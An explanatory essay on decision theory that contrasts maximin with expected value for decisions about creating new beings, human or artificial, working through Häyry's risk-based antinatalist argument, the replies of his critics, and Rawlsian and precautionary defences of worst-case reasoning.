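# Maximin versus expected value in decisions about creating new agents

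## What do maximin and expected value say about creating a being?

Maximin and expected value are two rules for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. Under maximin, the chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is. Under expected value, the chooser weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Here the choice is whether to create a new being, meaning any agent, human or artificial, whose life can go well or badly for it.

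Maximin and expected value can lead to opposite decisions about whether to create a being. Some antinatalists argue that having children is wrong because a child's life might turn out terribly. Their opponents reply that a small chance of a terrible life has to be weighed against a large chance of a good one. The same disagreement now extends to AI systems, because some researchers think they could come to suffer.

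### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists set out an uncertain choice as a table. In *Decision Theory*, an introduction to the field, Thoma uses the example of choosing between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year in her home town. The rows are these two options, and the columns are states of the world, which are conditions that affect the result but that the chooser cannot control. Here, the two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't. Each cell holds the outcome of taking that option in that state. Thoma values a year on a seaworthy boat at 200, on an unseaworthy one at 20, and at home at 100 in either state. She assumes an even chance that the boat is seaworthy.

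The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With probabilities p and values v, and one term for each state:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₘvₘ

For the boat this comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying at home, so she should sail. (Thoma's own term is expected utility, and on some readings a utility only registers what the chooser prefers. In the ethics of creating beings the numbers measure how good an outcome is. That is closer to the "expected moral goodness" which, as she notes, many consequentialists want agents to maximise.)

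For maximin, Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an exact statement and traces it to a 1950 book by Abraham Wald. The value of an option equals the value of its worst possible final outcome, and one should choose an option for which that value is highest:

Maximin value = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₘ)

The worst outcome on the boat has a value of 20, and the worst at home has a value of 100. A follower of maximin therefore stays at home, and would do so even if the boat were 99.9% certain to be seaworthy.

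The rules also differ in what the chooser must know. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, while expected value needs probabilities and a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*, a set of lecture slides by Gray, places maximin among the rules for a chooser who knows what each option leads to in each state but has no idea how probable the states are. Using maximin when the probabilities are known means ignoring them, which needs its own defence.

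Maximin is sometimes confused with John Rawls's difference principle, also known as the maximin equity criterion, which ranks the basic arrangements of a society by how their worst-off members fare. Rawls's principle concerns how advantages are divided among people, whereas the maximin discussed here is a rule for a single chooser who is uncertain what will happen. Gustafsson distinguishes the two and points out that Rawls did not accept the decision rule as a general principle of rational choice.

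### The welfare scale and its zero

The values in a table about creating a being are welfare levels, which measure how good or bad a whole life is for the one who lives it. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that rank outcomes containing different numbers of people, reports the usual assumption that the scale is cardinal, meaning that one difference in welfare can be twice or fifty times as large as another. Expected value requires a cardinal scale. Zero is the threshold above which a life is worth living.

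That threshold is surprisingly hard to locate. People often call a good life "better than nothing", and it is unclear what they are comparing, because nothing is not a life that anyone could lead. In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) examines three common ways of making sense of this comparison and finds a limitation in each.

One way to judge whether a life is good is to count the good and bad things in it and see which there are more of. This method fails if pain counts for more than pleasure. Suppose each unit of pain cancels two units of pleasure. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of −3. The first life would count as good because it contains more pleasure than pain, and the second would count as bad, even though the first is worse.

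Another way is to compare a life with an empty one, such as the life of someone in a permanent coma who feels neither pleasure nor pain. This handles Brown's two lives correctly, since both count as worse than the empty one. It won't satisfy those who think an empty life is already bad, or those whose theory of welfare doesn't add up good and bad ingredients.

The remaining definition says that a life is good if it is better for the person than never having existed. Brown thinks such comparisons are meaningless. Even a reader who disagrees has a reason to avoid this definition here, because it builds a disputed answer into the scale. Brown imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her. Someone can coherently say that her life is bad but that her parents did not harm her by creating her, because she had no better life to lose. A scale on which "below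 zero" meant "worse than not existing" would rule out that position. It is safer to let zero stand for a neutral life, with the empty life as a rough guide to what that is like.

### A 1% chance of a terrible life

Suppose a being, if created, would have a 99% chance of a life moderately worth living, valued at +20, and a 1% chance of a life of extreme misery, valued at −1,000. These figures are invented. For now, not creating the being counts as 0.

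| Option | Life goes well (99%) | Life goes badly (1%) | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create the being | +20 | −1,000 | −1,000 | +9.8 |
| Do not create it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of creating is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 19.8 − 10 = +9.8. This is greater than 0, so expected value favours creation. Maximin forbids it because the worst outcome, −1,000, is below 0.

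The zeros in the bottom row are provisional, because philosophers disagree about whether non-creation belongs on this scale. Nobody exists in that row, so a zero there does not mean a neutral life.

Expected value favours creating the being if the chance of the bad life is below one in 51, or about 1.96%, and favours not creating it if the chance is higher. If p is that chance, the expected value of creating is 20(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 20 − 1,020p, which is zero when p = 20/1,020. In general, the threshold is the welfare of the good life divided by the difference in welfare between the good life and the bad one.

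Maximin advises against creating the being whether the chance of a bad life is 2%, one in a million or one in a billion. The verdict changes only if a bad life is impossible. The worst outcome of creating is then +20, which is better than the 0 for not creating, so maximin favours creation. Maximin therefore rules out creation whenever a life below zero is possible and not creating counts as zero, but it doesn't rule out new lives as such.

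The expected value of +9.8 supports creation, but less securely than it may seem. Changing one assumption at a time, it falls to −0.4 if the risk doubles to 2%, to −0.2 if the bad life is twice as bad, and to −0.1 if the good life has half the welfare. The result also depends on where zero is set. If the threshold of a life worth living were ten points higher, the same two lives would count as +10 and −1,010, and the expected value would be −0.2. Anyone who relies on expected value therefore needs fairly precise answers to questions that nobody can answer precisely. Maximin avoids most of that work, which is part of its appeal.

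A different difficulty for maximin is that its verdict can depend on which remote possibilities the chooser lists. A table with two columns is very coarse. Thoma describes an ideal, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, of a "grand world" table that includes every eventuality relevant to the choice; real choosers use simplified "small world" tables. For expected value, the simplification often does little harm. Adding a column in which the being lives at −5,000, with a probability of one in a billion, lowers the expected value by about five millionths of a point, but under maximin that column alone determines the verdict. The verdict happens to stay the same in this example. But if all of a being's listed lives are above zero, maximin favours creating it until someone adds a one-in-a-billion column with a life at −1, and then maximin forbids it.

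Gray also covers several other rules, which give different answers for this table. Maximax compares best outcomes, so it favours creation, since +20 beats 0. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best available in a given state. It favours non-creation, because creating could fall short by 1,000 and not creating by only 20. A compromise rule gives the best outcome a weight between 0 and 1, depending on the chooser's optimism, and gives the rest of the weight to the worst outcome. It favours creation only if the weight on the best outcome exceeds about 98%. The calculation is the same as for the break-even probability, except that the weight reflects the chooser's optimism instead of evidence. Gray remarks that there is little consensus about which rule is right when probabilities are unknown.

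### Two claims that need separate defences

The philosopher Häyry, in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (2004), concluded from a table much like this one that having children is irrational. Two claims stand behind a conclusion of that kind:

- **The worst-case claim:** when someone decides whether to create a being, the worst life that the being might have should settle the matter.
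- **The no-harm claim:** if the being is never created, nobody is harmed, because there is nobody who misses out.

The worst-case claim is a rule for choosing an option once the table is complete. The no-harm claim is about whom an option affects, and so about what belongs in the table's bottom row before anyone applies a rule. The two are easy to confuse because both count against creation and one person often holds both.

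Maximin and the no-harm claim are independent, since a person can accept either one and reject the other. Someone who accepts the no-harm claim, and therefore puts 0 in the bottom row, can still choose by expected value and create the being for its +9.8. Someone else might reject the no-harm claim and count non-creation as a real loss whenever the life would have been good. If that loss is −20, the worst outcome of non-creation is still far better than −1,000, so maximin still forbids creation. If there were no risk and the being were certain to live at +20, maximin would favour creating it, even though, on the no-harm claim, not creating it would still harm nobody.

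Häyry keeps the two claims separate in his later writing. In a reply to critics, *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited* (2005), he divides his argument into lettered claims. The maximin rule is claim (a), which Holm, the critic he answers there, had attacked. The comparison between life and non-existence is a different claim. *If you must give them a gift then give them the gift of nonexistence* (2022) lists risk, consent and a moral asymmetry between good and bad lives as distinct grounds for antinatalism. A good objection to maximin therefore does not count against the no-harm claim, nor does a defence of that claim show that the decision should rest on the worst case.

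### The same table for an AI system

For AI systems, the table needs another column for the possibility that the system feels nothing and so has no welfare. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) modelled how confident one should be that current large language models have a capacity for consciousness. Their results ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on their assumptions, and they warn against reading this as an empirical range. If an unfeeling system counts as 0, such doubt shrinks the expected value of creation (at 0.01, from 9.8 to 0.098) but cannot make it negative, and maximin still judges creation by the −1,000 outcome. The odds of misery in a system that does feel matter more, and developers have no equivalent of the long human record that parents can consult to estimate them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and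 Saad (2025) point out that advanced systems would take far more computing power to develop than to run, so their makers could copy them cheaply and sell their labour. At the example's odds, a million sentient copies would mean about 10,000 miserable lives if each copy's fate were independent, or a 1% chance of a million miserable lives if all shared one fate. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) links the prospect of suffering on a vast scale to antinatalist reasoning and to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on research that might produce it. The table lists only the being's own welfare, so it leaves out the large benefits that developers promise everyone else. It may also need a third row for deliberately building AI without consciousness, which *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes. If developers could be sure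 they had done this, it would remove the −1,000 and might keep much of the benefit to others.

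## How does the maximin argument against having children run?

Häyry first made the argument in a two-page note in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, written as a parody of a clinical paper. The "syndrome" of its title is the urge to have children, and the "cure" is telling would-be parents that the urge may not be rational. In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* (2022), he described the defence as sincere, though the wording was not serious.

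### From the worst outcome to irrationality

The argument has two premises:

1. It is irrational to choose a course of action that can realistically lead to the worst possible outcome.
2. For anyone who could instead remain childless, having a child always carries a realistic risk of that outcome.

It follows that having a child is always irrational.

Häyry identifies the first premise with maximin, but maximin ignores probability, whereas his premise counts only what can "realistically" happen. This restriction excludes the one-in-a-billion possibilities that could otherwise decide every choice. It also makes the premise depend on probability, because an outcome is presumably unrealistic when it is improbable enough. Häyry sets no threshold, so a couple with good reason to think that their child is extremely unlikely to have a terrible life could accept the premise as worded and deny that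 it applies to them.

In his 2022 retrospect, Häyry rephrases the rule as minimising the probability of maximum harm, which is not quite maximin. Suppose a couple will have a child anyway and can choose between a plan with a 1% risk of a terrible life for the child and one with a 10% risk of the same life. Maximin ranks the plans equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad, while the rephrased rule favours the safer plan. Both rules count against having a child if not having one carries no risk, so the rephrasing does not affect Häyry's conclusion. But maximin as usually defined offers very little help to people who have already decided to become parents.

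For the second premise, Häyry compares what each choice means for the potential child. If the couple don't have a child, the choice neither harms nor benefits anyone, and he gives it a value of zero. If they do, the value may be positive, zero or negative, depending on their luck. In *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited*, he says this comparison assumes that some people would prefer non-existence to the lives they have, and that it makes sense to consider only how life is for the possible child.

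Häyry's evidence that some lives are bad comes from "wrongful life" cases, in which people sue their parents or doctors, claiming they would have been better off unborn. A claim for damages is not ideal evidence of how someone rates her own life, and Brown's doubts about comparing a life with non-existence apply here too. Still, the argument needs only the possibility of a life below zero, which most of Häyry's critics grant.

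Leaving out everyone's interests except the child's has a larger effect, because it changes what "irrational" means. People usually call a choice irrational when it serves the chooser's own aims badly. A couple who badly want a child and accept a small risk on the child's behalf may be serving their aims very well. Their choice is irrational by Häyry's argument only if they were trying to choose for the child's sake alone, and whether they ought to do that is a moral question.

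Häyry aims the argument partly at supporters of genetic selection. He took its reasoning from an argument that it would be irrational to allow hereditary diseases that early selection could prevent. He replies that the same reasoning applies to every child, since no amount of screening guarantees a good life. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends screening by appealing to worst cases, but not to someone who defends it because it improves a child's prospects on average.

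### The charge of gambling with another's life

Häyry also thinks that having children is immoral, on what he calls "slightly separate grounds". He believes that it is wrong to cause avoidable suffering to others, and draws two objections from this. One is that every human being suffers at some point, so every parent who could have declined to have a child is to blame. This objection doesn't depend on risk, since it would condemn creating a child who was certain to live at +20 if that life included some pain.

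The other objection is about risk. Because parents can't guarantee that a child's life will be better than non-existence, Häyry accuses them of "gambling on other people's lives, whatever the outcome". On his view, the parents of a happy child also gambled and were merely lucky. He adds that the "probability of this outcome does not necessarily matter", since a real possibility is enough for him.

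This resembles maximin, but someone could hold either view without the other. A person might think it rational to accept small risks of disaster in her own life but wrong to impose them on anyone else.

Häyry does not try to convince parents that they acted immorally by having children. Those with happy children are unlikely to agree, and telling those whose children suffer would only make them unhappier. He therefore bases his practical advice on the claim about rationality. He suggests that counsellors could tell people that, "according to at least one philosopher", it would be all right not to have children. This is much weaker than the claim that having children is always irrational. It also needs much less support than Häyry gives it, since anyone who thinks there is no duty to have children can accept it, including people who choose by expected value in most other matters.

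### The replies in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

Holm (2004) made the most direct objection to maximin in *Why it is not strongly irrational to have children*. As Häyry reports it, Holm argued that deliberately allowing a low probability of the worst outcome is not irrational. In the example with a 99% chance of +20 and a 1% chance of −1,000, Holm's point would let a couple go ahead while still taking the −1,000 into account as a 1% chance.

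According to *The rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome revisited*, Holm assumed that Häyry's argument works only if maximin is the sole criterion of rationality. The 2004 note makes no such claim. In it, Häyry says that many accounts of rationality are arguably defensible, and that nobody can settle morality, law or social policy by appealing to just one. This makes his position more modest, but if maximin is one reasonable standard among several, having children is irrational by that standard and may be rational by another. A would-be parent then needs some further reason to prefer Häyry's standard. The note offers little beyond an appeal to "reasonable precaution" and to Rawls, whose own use of worst-case reasoning was for people who did not know the odds.

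According to *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome—a perspective from Israel* (Simonstein, 2005), Rebecca Bennett accepts that having children may be irrational but argues that it is morally defensible in most cases. She compares it with falling in love and dancing, which may also have little rational justification but without which many people would find life unbearable. For her, the moral question is whether the child can be expected to have a worthwhile life. If so, she thinks being born is in the child's interests, because it is that child's only chance of existing. This last step is contentious, since a child who is never conceived has no interests to neglect. But her main point, that a choice can be hard to justify by a theory of rationality and still wrong nobody, doesn't depend on it.

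Sahin Aksoy denied that a life can be worse than non-existence. He held that existence is the precondition of everything good or bad, and that every life is worth living if the only alternative is non-existence. If Aksoy were right, the worst outcome of having a child would be better than zero, and Häyry's maximin rule would favour having one. But his position is hard to defend, because some infants live briefly and with little but pain. Even if existence is a precondition of anything good, it doesn't follow that their lives contained enough good to be worth living.

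Aksoy also held that doctors and counsellors should not tell a couple that having a child is irrational or immoral. Simonstein reports Aksoy's view that children are the biggest dream of many married couples and "the major goal in a couple's life". Häyry's table omits that goal because it lists only the child's welfare. Adding the parents' disappointment would put a negative number in the row for not having a child, though under maximin that disappointment would hardly outweigh a life of extreme misery.

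### A ban that would also cover driving

The moral charge faces a different problem, which Magnusson (2022) brings out in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*. He states the general principle behind the charge, that nobody may impose a risk of catastrophic harm on others without their consent, however improbable the harm. By catastrophic he means grave enough to make us question whether the person suffering the harm could have a worthwhile life. Creating a child always carries some such risk, so the principle always forbids it.

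Magnusson objects that the principle would also forbid driving, flying planes, invasive medical procedures and even intimate relationships. People normally accept these because the benefits are large and disaster is sufficiently unlikely. When disaster becomes more likely, as when a plane has mechanical problems or would have to fly through dangerous weather, the same benefits no longer justify the risk. He thinks that having children works in the same way. A defensible principle might rule it out for a couple whose child would be born into hopeless poverty, or would be likely to have a condition incompatible with a minimally decent life, without ruling it out for everyone. (He finds more promise in a different argument for antinatalism, which turns on the reasons for imposing a risk.)

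Some of his examples are weaker than others. Airline passengers and most surgical patients have agreed to the risk. Häyry could also point out that withholding surgery may be as catastrophic as performing it, and that if nobody drove, ambulances would not arrive. The worst outcome in those cases is terrible whatever one does, so maximin does not clearly forbid surgery or driving. Not having a child is different, because on Häyry's reckoning its worst outcome for the potential child is zero.

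That reply doesn't cover a drive taken purely for pleasure. The pedestrian whom the driver might hit has agreed to nothing, and the driver could be certain of not hitting anyone by staying home. If the probability of catastrophe made no difference, the drive would be wrong. Hardly anyone believes that, and it is hard to see how the drive could be permissible unless it matters that an accident is unlikely. But if probability matters, the mere possibility of a terrible life can't be enough to condemn having a child.

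### The sealed box

Häyry's illustration makes the bare possibility look more troubling. In another article from 2004, which he quotes in his 2022 paper on the gift of nonexistence, he imagines someone who has inherited a sealed box. It probably contains valuable jewellery, but there is a smaller, realistic chance that it contains explosives set to go off when it is opened. The owner can keep the box shut for ever or give it to a stranger who knows nothing about the contents and cannot help but open it. If it explodes, the stranger will be badly injured for life.

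Most people would presumably keep the box. But the example doesn't state the odds, and bombs are vivid, so people may well be reluctant to hand it over because they imagine a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred. If so, their reluctance is no evidence that tiny risks are impermissible. Giving a stranger's child a bicycle also carries some chance of a lifelong injury, and few people think this is wrong.

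Häyry acknowledges that the box differs from procreation because the stranger already exists. He concedes that giving it to her without her consent could sometimes be rational, since she might be in dire need of the jewellery, and refusing to take the chance could then be "unnecessarily timid". He argues that would-be parents cannot use this justification, because no potential child needs to be born. He relies here on what he calls the principle of actual or prospective existence, which says that in judging an action, one should not count the imagined needs of beings who will never exist.

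But the difference also weakens the argument against having children. The injured stranger loses the healthy life she would otherwise have had, whereas a child born into misery had no better life to lose. If the child's non-existence beforehand removes the need that could have justified the gift, it also removes the most familiar complaint against the giver. A miserable child may have another kind of complaint, but the box example does not establish one.

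*Liberal Utilitarianism—Yes, But for Whom?* challenges the principle itself with the case of a couple who could conceive now and have a child who will be sick and in pain throughout its life, or could wait a month. It argues that the case is a reason to reject the principle or at least revise it. But it also treats not having children as the morally safe option, because nonexistence cannot be bad. Häyry could therefore give up his principle and still keep the zero in his table.

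### What remains after the 2022 retreat

By 2022 Häyry was describing his original reading of maximin as "perhaps its most precautionary interpretation", and his conclusion that having children is always irrational as perhaps "too categorical". He credits Magnusson and the philosopher David Wasserman with analyses that question it. His revised argument is "positional", meaning he applies it only to himself and those who share his values. He also accepts that would-be parents differ in their attitudes to risk. Some think any risk is worth taking, some weigh good outcomes against bad ones, and some want to avoid the worst no matter what.

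Häyry's values are unusual. He imagines a trustworthy, all-powerful entity offering to end his consciousness while an avatar lives out the rest of his life exactly as he would have, so that nobody ever notices. He would accept. He isn't depressed, and he says his life has been relatively good. But he expects only small pleasures, such as the morning coffee, to set against inevitable frustrations, and he would rather not experience the remainder. He includes the avatar to separate this preference from any wish to die, since people who see little value in their own lives often go on living for the sake of others. This also responds to Bennett's suggestion that someone so opposed to suffering ought to favour ending existing lives, including his own.

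Häyry holds that any chance of creating someone who would accept the offer is reason enough not to have a child. This reasoning has a gap because the offer concerns only the rest of a life. A person could decline the remaining years and still think that their life as a whole had been well worth starting.

Even without that gap, the argument requires extreme caution as well as pessimism. Suppose, with invented figures, that one child in ten would grow up to accept the offer and have a life at −1, while the other nine would live at +20. The expected value of having a child is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1 = +17.9. Someone could share much of Häyry's pessimism about such lives and still think this an excellent prospect. Only maximin forbids having the child, and forbidding it to avoid a life just below zero is much harder to defend than refusing to risk extreme misery.

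The 2022 paper turns the argument into a series of questions that a counsellor asks would-be parents. The first is whether the child's best interest is an important factor in their decision. The counsellor then asks whether they believe that some lives are bad, what kind of badness they would risk, and at what probability. If they would not risk a bad life that is "possible, not very probable", the counsellor advises them not to have children, as in the original argument. Häyry doubts that many people will be this cautious. He expects more of them to hesitate at a "reasonably probable" risk of a considerably lower quality of life, which he regards as the default threshold for all but bold risk-takers.

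At that threshold, Häyry's view is close to Magnusson's, since both think that a high enough risk can make having a child wrong. They still disagree about small risks, and there the revised argument gives little reason for caution to anyone who does not already share Häyry's. It can show a couple who say they would never take any chance with a child's happiness that having a child breaks their own standard. But it gives them no reason to keep that standard once they see the conflict.

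Häyry has since put more weight on a moral theory than on maximin. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, Häyry (2024) defends ending human and factory-animal reproduction on the basis of a form of negative utilitarianism, the family of views that gives priority to reducing suffering. He calls the conclusion "purely moral" and supports only voluntary human extinction. He also asks whether a policy of no births should extend to machine consciousness.

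## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

Häyry appealed to Rawls in support of maximin, but Rawls recommended the rule only in special circumstances. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, recalls that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s decision theorists mostly favoured Wald's maximin and related rules when probabilities were unknown. They then noticed how often these rules lead to unacceptable choices, and most switched to maximising expected utility.

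Rawls revived maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for an imaginary choice. People must agree on the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their own talents, wealth and social position. Rawls argued that they would compare societies by the worst position in each, because their situation has three features. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Rawls's account of them:

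- The choosers have no reliable way to tell how probable the outcomes are.
- They care very little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options they would turn down have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three of these features hold to the highest degree, and otherwise regarded maximin as a rule of thumb. In later work he gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two features. So if parents know something about the odds, that weakens a Rawlsian argument against having children but may not defeat it.

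### What parents and developers know about the odds

Magnusson points out that parents can make reasonable projections from the average quality of life in their society, the risks of living there and their own capacity to care for a child. He thinks they can usually be confident that a life worse than non-existence is very improbable. In the example used so far, a couple who choose by expected value don't need an exact figure for the chance of a terrible life. They need to know only whether it is above or below about 2%.

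Magnusson, however, is mistaken that the people behind Rawls's veil must assign an equal probability to each outcome for lack of information, and that this makes them averse to risk. The assumption of equal probabilities comes from Harsanyi, who had used a similar imaginary choice in papers of 1953 and 1955. Rawls agreed that equal probabilities would be the reasonable choice if people behind the veil used any, but he objected to their using probabilities without evidence.

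The two assumptions lead to different choices. Suppose a society has three equally common positions, worth 9, 50 and 60 under scheme A and 10, 20 and 25 under scheme B. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be in each position expects 39.7 under A and 18.3 under B, so she chooses A. Someone using maximin chooses B, because its worst position is worth 10 and A's is worth 9. Assuming equal probabilities leads to Harsanyi's own principle, which ranks societies by average utility, and can't explain why anyone would use maximin. This mistake doesn't undermine Magnusson's argument about parents, which relies only on the contrast between people who have evidence about the odds and people who have none.

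Assigning equal probabilities also would not help someone who really had no evidence about how a new life would go. With one column for a good life worth +20 and one for a terrible life worth −1,000, the expected value of creating the being is −490. If the chooser splits the good column into 99 kinds of good life, each worth +20, the expected value becomes +9.8, even though nothing about the being has changed. Sunstein calls treating unknown probabilities as equal "essentially arbitrary".

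AI developers, who have no record of similar lives to consult, are much closer to Rawls's situation than parents are.

### What the chooser gives up

Rawls's condition about gains is awkward to apply here because the people behind his veil would be giving up gains of their own. A couple who decide against having a child give up their own hopes and also the good life the child might have had, and most would-be parents care a great deal about both. The condition fits a chooser who considers only the child and believes that nobody misses out on a life that never begins, as Häyry does, because that chooser sees no loss in turning down a chance of +20.

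But this means that Rawls's conditions lend Häyry little independent support. The no-harm claim is about whether non-creation gives up anything that matters, and someone who rejects that claim will say the condition fails.

For developers, the case for maximin depends largely on the alternative to building a sentient system. Sunstein observes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If the alternative is no system, the condition about gains fails. If the alternative is an equally useful system that feels nothing, the developer gives up very little, and maximin becomes much more sensible. The developer would still have to be able to tell the two kinds of system apart.

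Parents and developers both might create a being with a welfare of −1,000, an outcome that is hard to accept. People who want a child can suffer lasting grief if they don't have one, though this is hardly as bad as a life at −1,000. A developer choosing between a sentient system and an equally useful one without feelings might therefore come close to meeting all of Rawls's conditions, whereas an ordinary couple clearly meet only the one about intolerable outcomes.

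### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so she would have to fly, and the plane might crash. If she stays, she will have a poor job but, Harsanyi assumes, no risk of dying. Maximin requires her to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much she prefers the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

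He thinks the rule's basic fault is that it lets an event settle a decision no matter how unlikely the chooser thinks it is. He also argues that someone who follows maximin doesn't avoid probabilities, because she acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

Harsanyi's charge is exaggerated for a single choice, but it fairly describes someone who follows maximin whatever the payoffs. Someone who declines to create a being in the +20 and −1,000 example makes the same choice as a person who goes by expected value and puts the chance of misery at 2%. But if the good life were worth +1,000,000, maximin would still forbid creation, while a person who went by expected value would refuse only if she put the chance of misery above 99.9%.

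Rawls could reply that maximin does not suit the Chicago case, because the traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but holds that it does so only when the option it picks has the highest expected utility, or close to it.

Harsanyi also denies that a rational chooser can do without probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate doesn't. If you take the bet on a win, Harsanyi infers that you put the candidate's chance at one half or more.

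Sunstein accepts that one can infer probabilities from choices in this way, but doesn't think this makes them worth acting on. His two Labradors make decisions about cars and strangers, and an observer could infer probabilities from those too. In an example he borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would rely on it. Sunstein seems right, because Harsanyi's bets show that an observer can describe a chooser as though she had probabilities, but they don't help a developer find out what the probabilities are.

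The flight also differs from creating a being in a way that favours Häyry. If the traveller stays in New York, she has to live with the bad job, whereas no child has to live with a couple's decision not to have one. Häyry could therefore agree that the traveller should fly and still object to having children. Harsanyi also argues that people in the better positions of a society would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had been too cautious behind the veil. The same difference limits this argument, because people who are never born can't complain.

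### Rawls's conditions as a precautionary principle

Governments sometimes appeal to a "precautionary principle", which in its strong form requires them to act against a possible serious harm even when the science is unsettled. Critics find it vague and say it ignores the downsides of precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), tried to fix it by limiting it to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions.

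In Gardiner's introductory example, you will either receive $100 or be shot under option A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist under option B. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds, since an extra $50 is not much to give up. Sunstein points out that A might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million. The example therefore supports maximin only if the chooser has no idea of the odds.

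Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could reasonably be said to meet the conditions. Sunstein replies that rapid emissions cuts would have very large costs, and that strict limits on modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap food. He adds that the crop example now looks badly out of date. Applying Gardiner's principle to AI carries a similar risk, because the claim that little would be lost by holding back is a forecast that could prove wrong.

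If a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, the principle risks being trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify spending a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. The cases are hard when precaution requires giving up a lot, and there Rawls's condition about gains usually fails.

In his earlier book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein found maximin appealing whenever uncertainty is present. In *Maximin*, however, Sunstein (2020) calls it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of these, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already recommend avoiding the worst outcome. The other two are a lack of probabilities and the presence of "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than one would normally expect.

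His 2024 article still defends maximin against the common objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use it. The objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities and disregards them. If she has none, choosing by the worst case need not show any particular attitude to risk.

For such a chooser, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much she would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst case is better. Sunstein thinks this makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10.

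Sunstein's test supports not creating a being that might live at +20 or at −1,000, with no information about the odds, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain. It supports creating a being that might live at +20 or at −1, though maximin still forbids it. This improves on maximin, but the chooser now needs to know how much better or worse one life is than another. Sunstein also thinks that a complete lack of probabilities is rare in practice.

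Maximin has a further problem when no option rules out the worst outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about human extinction. Since nothing humanity does can exclude extinction, every option has the same worst outcome, and we can compare only how well each would go if extinction were near. Under maximin, we should then all enjoy ourselves as if extinction were imminent. One reply is that a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, so a follower of maximin should concentrate on preventing that. But unless some option excludes such a future, all the options again have the same worst outcome.

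A developer could face such a tie. If she declines to build a sentient system, a competitor may build one, so terrible lives are possible either way and maximin gives her no reason to hold back. She can break the tie by counting only the beings she creates herself, but she needs a reason for leaving the others out.

### Which outcomes are realistic?

Like Häyry, who counts only what can "realistically" happen, Gardiner restricts his principle to credible threats. Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, reports that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on some restriction of this kind.

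Sunstein finds this puzzling because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires some knowledge of its probability, which the chooser was supposed to lack. He suggests that Gardiner must mean that people can sometimes know that one outcome has a trivial chance without knowing the chances of the others. That reading is coherent, but it still requires the chooser to use some knowledge of probability.

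A probability cutoff also makes the verdict change abruptly. Suppose Häyry counted a terrible life as realistic only if its chance was at least 0.1%. At a chance of 0.11%, maximin would forbid having the child. At 0.09%, maximin would favour having the child because the terrible life would no longer be considered. The expected value would rise only from 18.9 to 19.1.

The result also depends on how the chooser groups the possibilities. If a 1% chance of a terrible life consists of twenty different misfortunes, each with a 0.05% chance, someone who considers them one at a time can ignore them all, but someone who adds them together can't. Adding them together is surely better, since the child's misery matters whatever causes it.

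Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers a way to define "realistic" without a probability cut-off. Decision theorists call a risk that one may ignore *de minimis*, and Smith identifies such risks by how abnormal they are. For him, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that, given the chooser's evidence, it would need more explanation than its absence. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that this theory would let people ignore the risk of high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, because such levels are so unusual. Smith replies that finding high levels in untested materials would not need special explanation just because the average is low, though finding them in materials that had passed thorough tests would.

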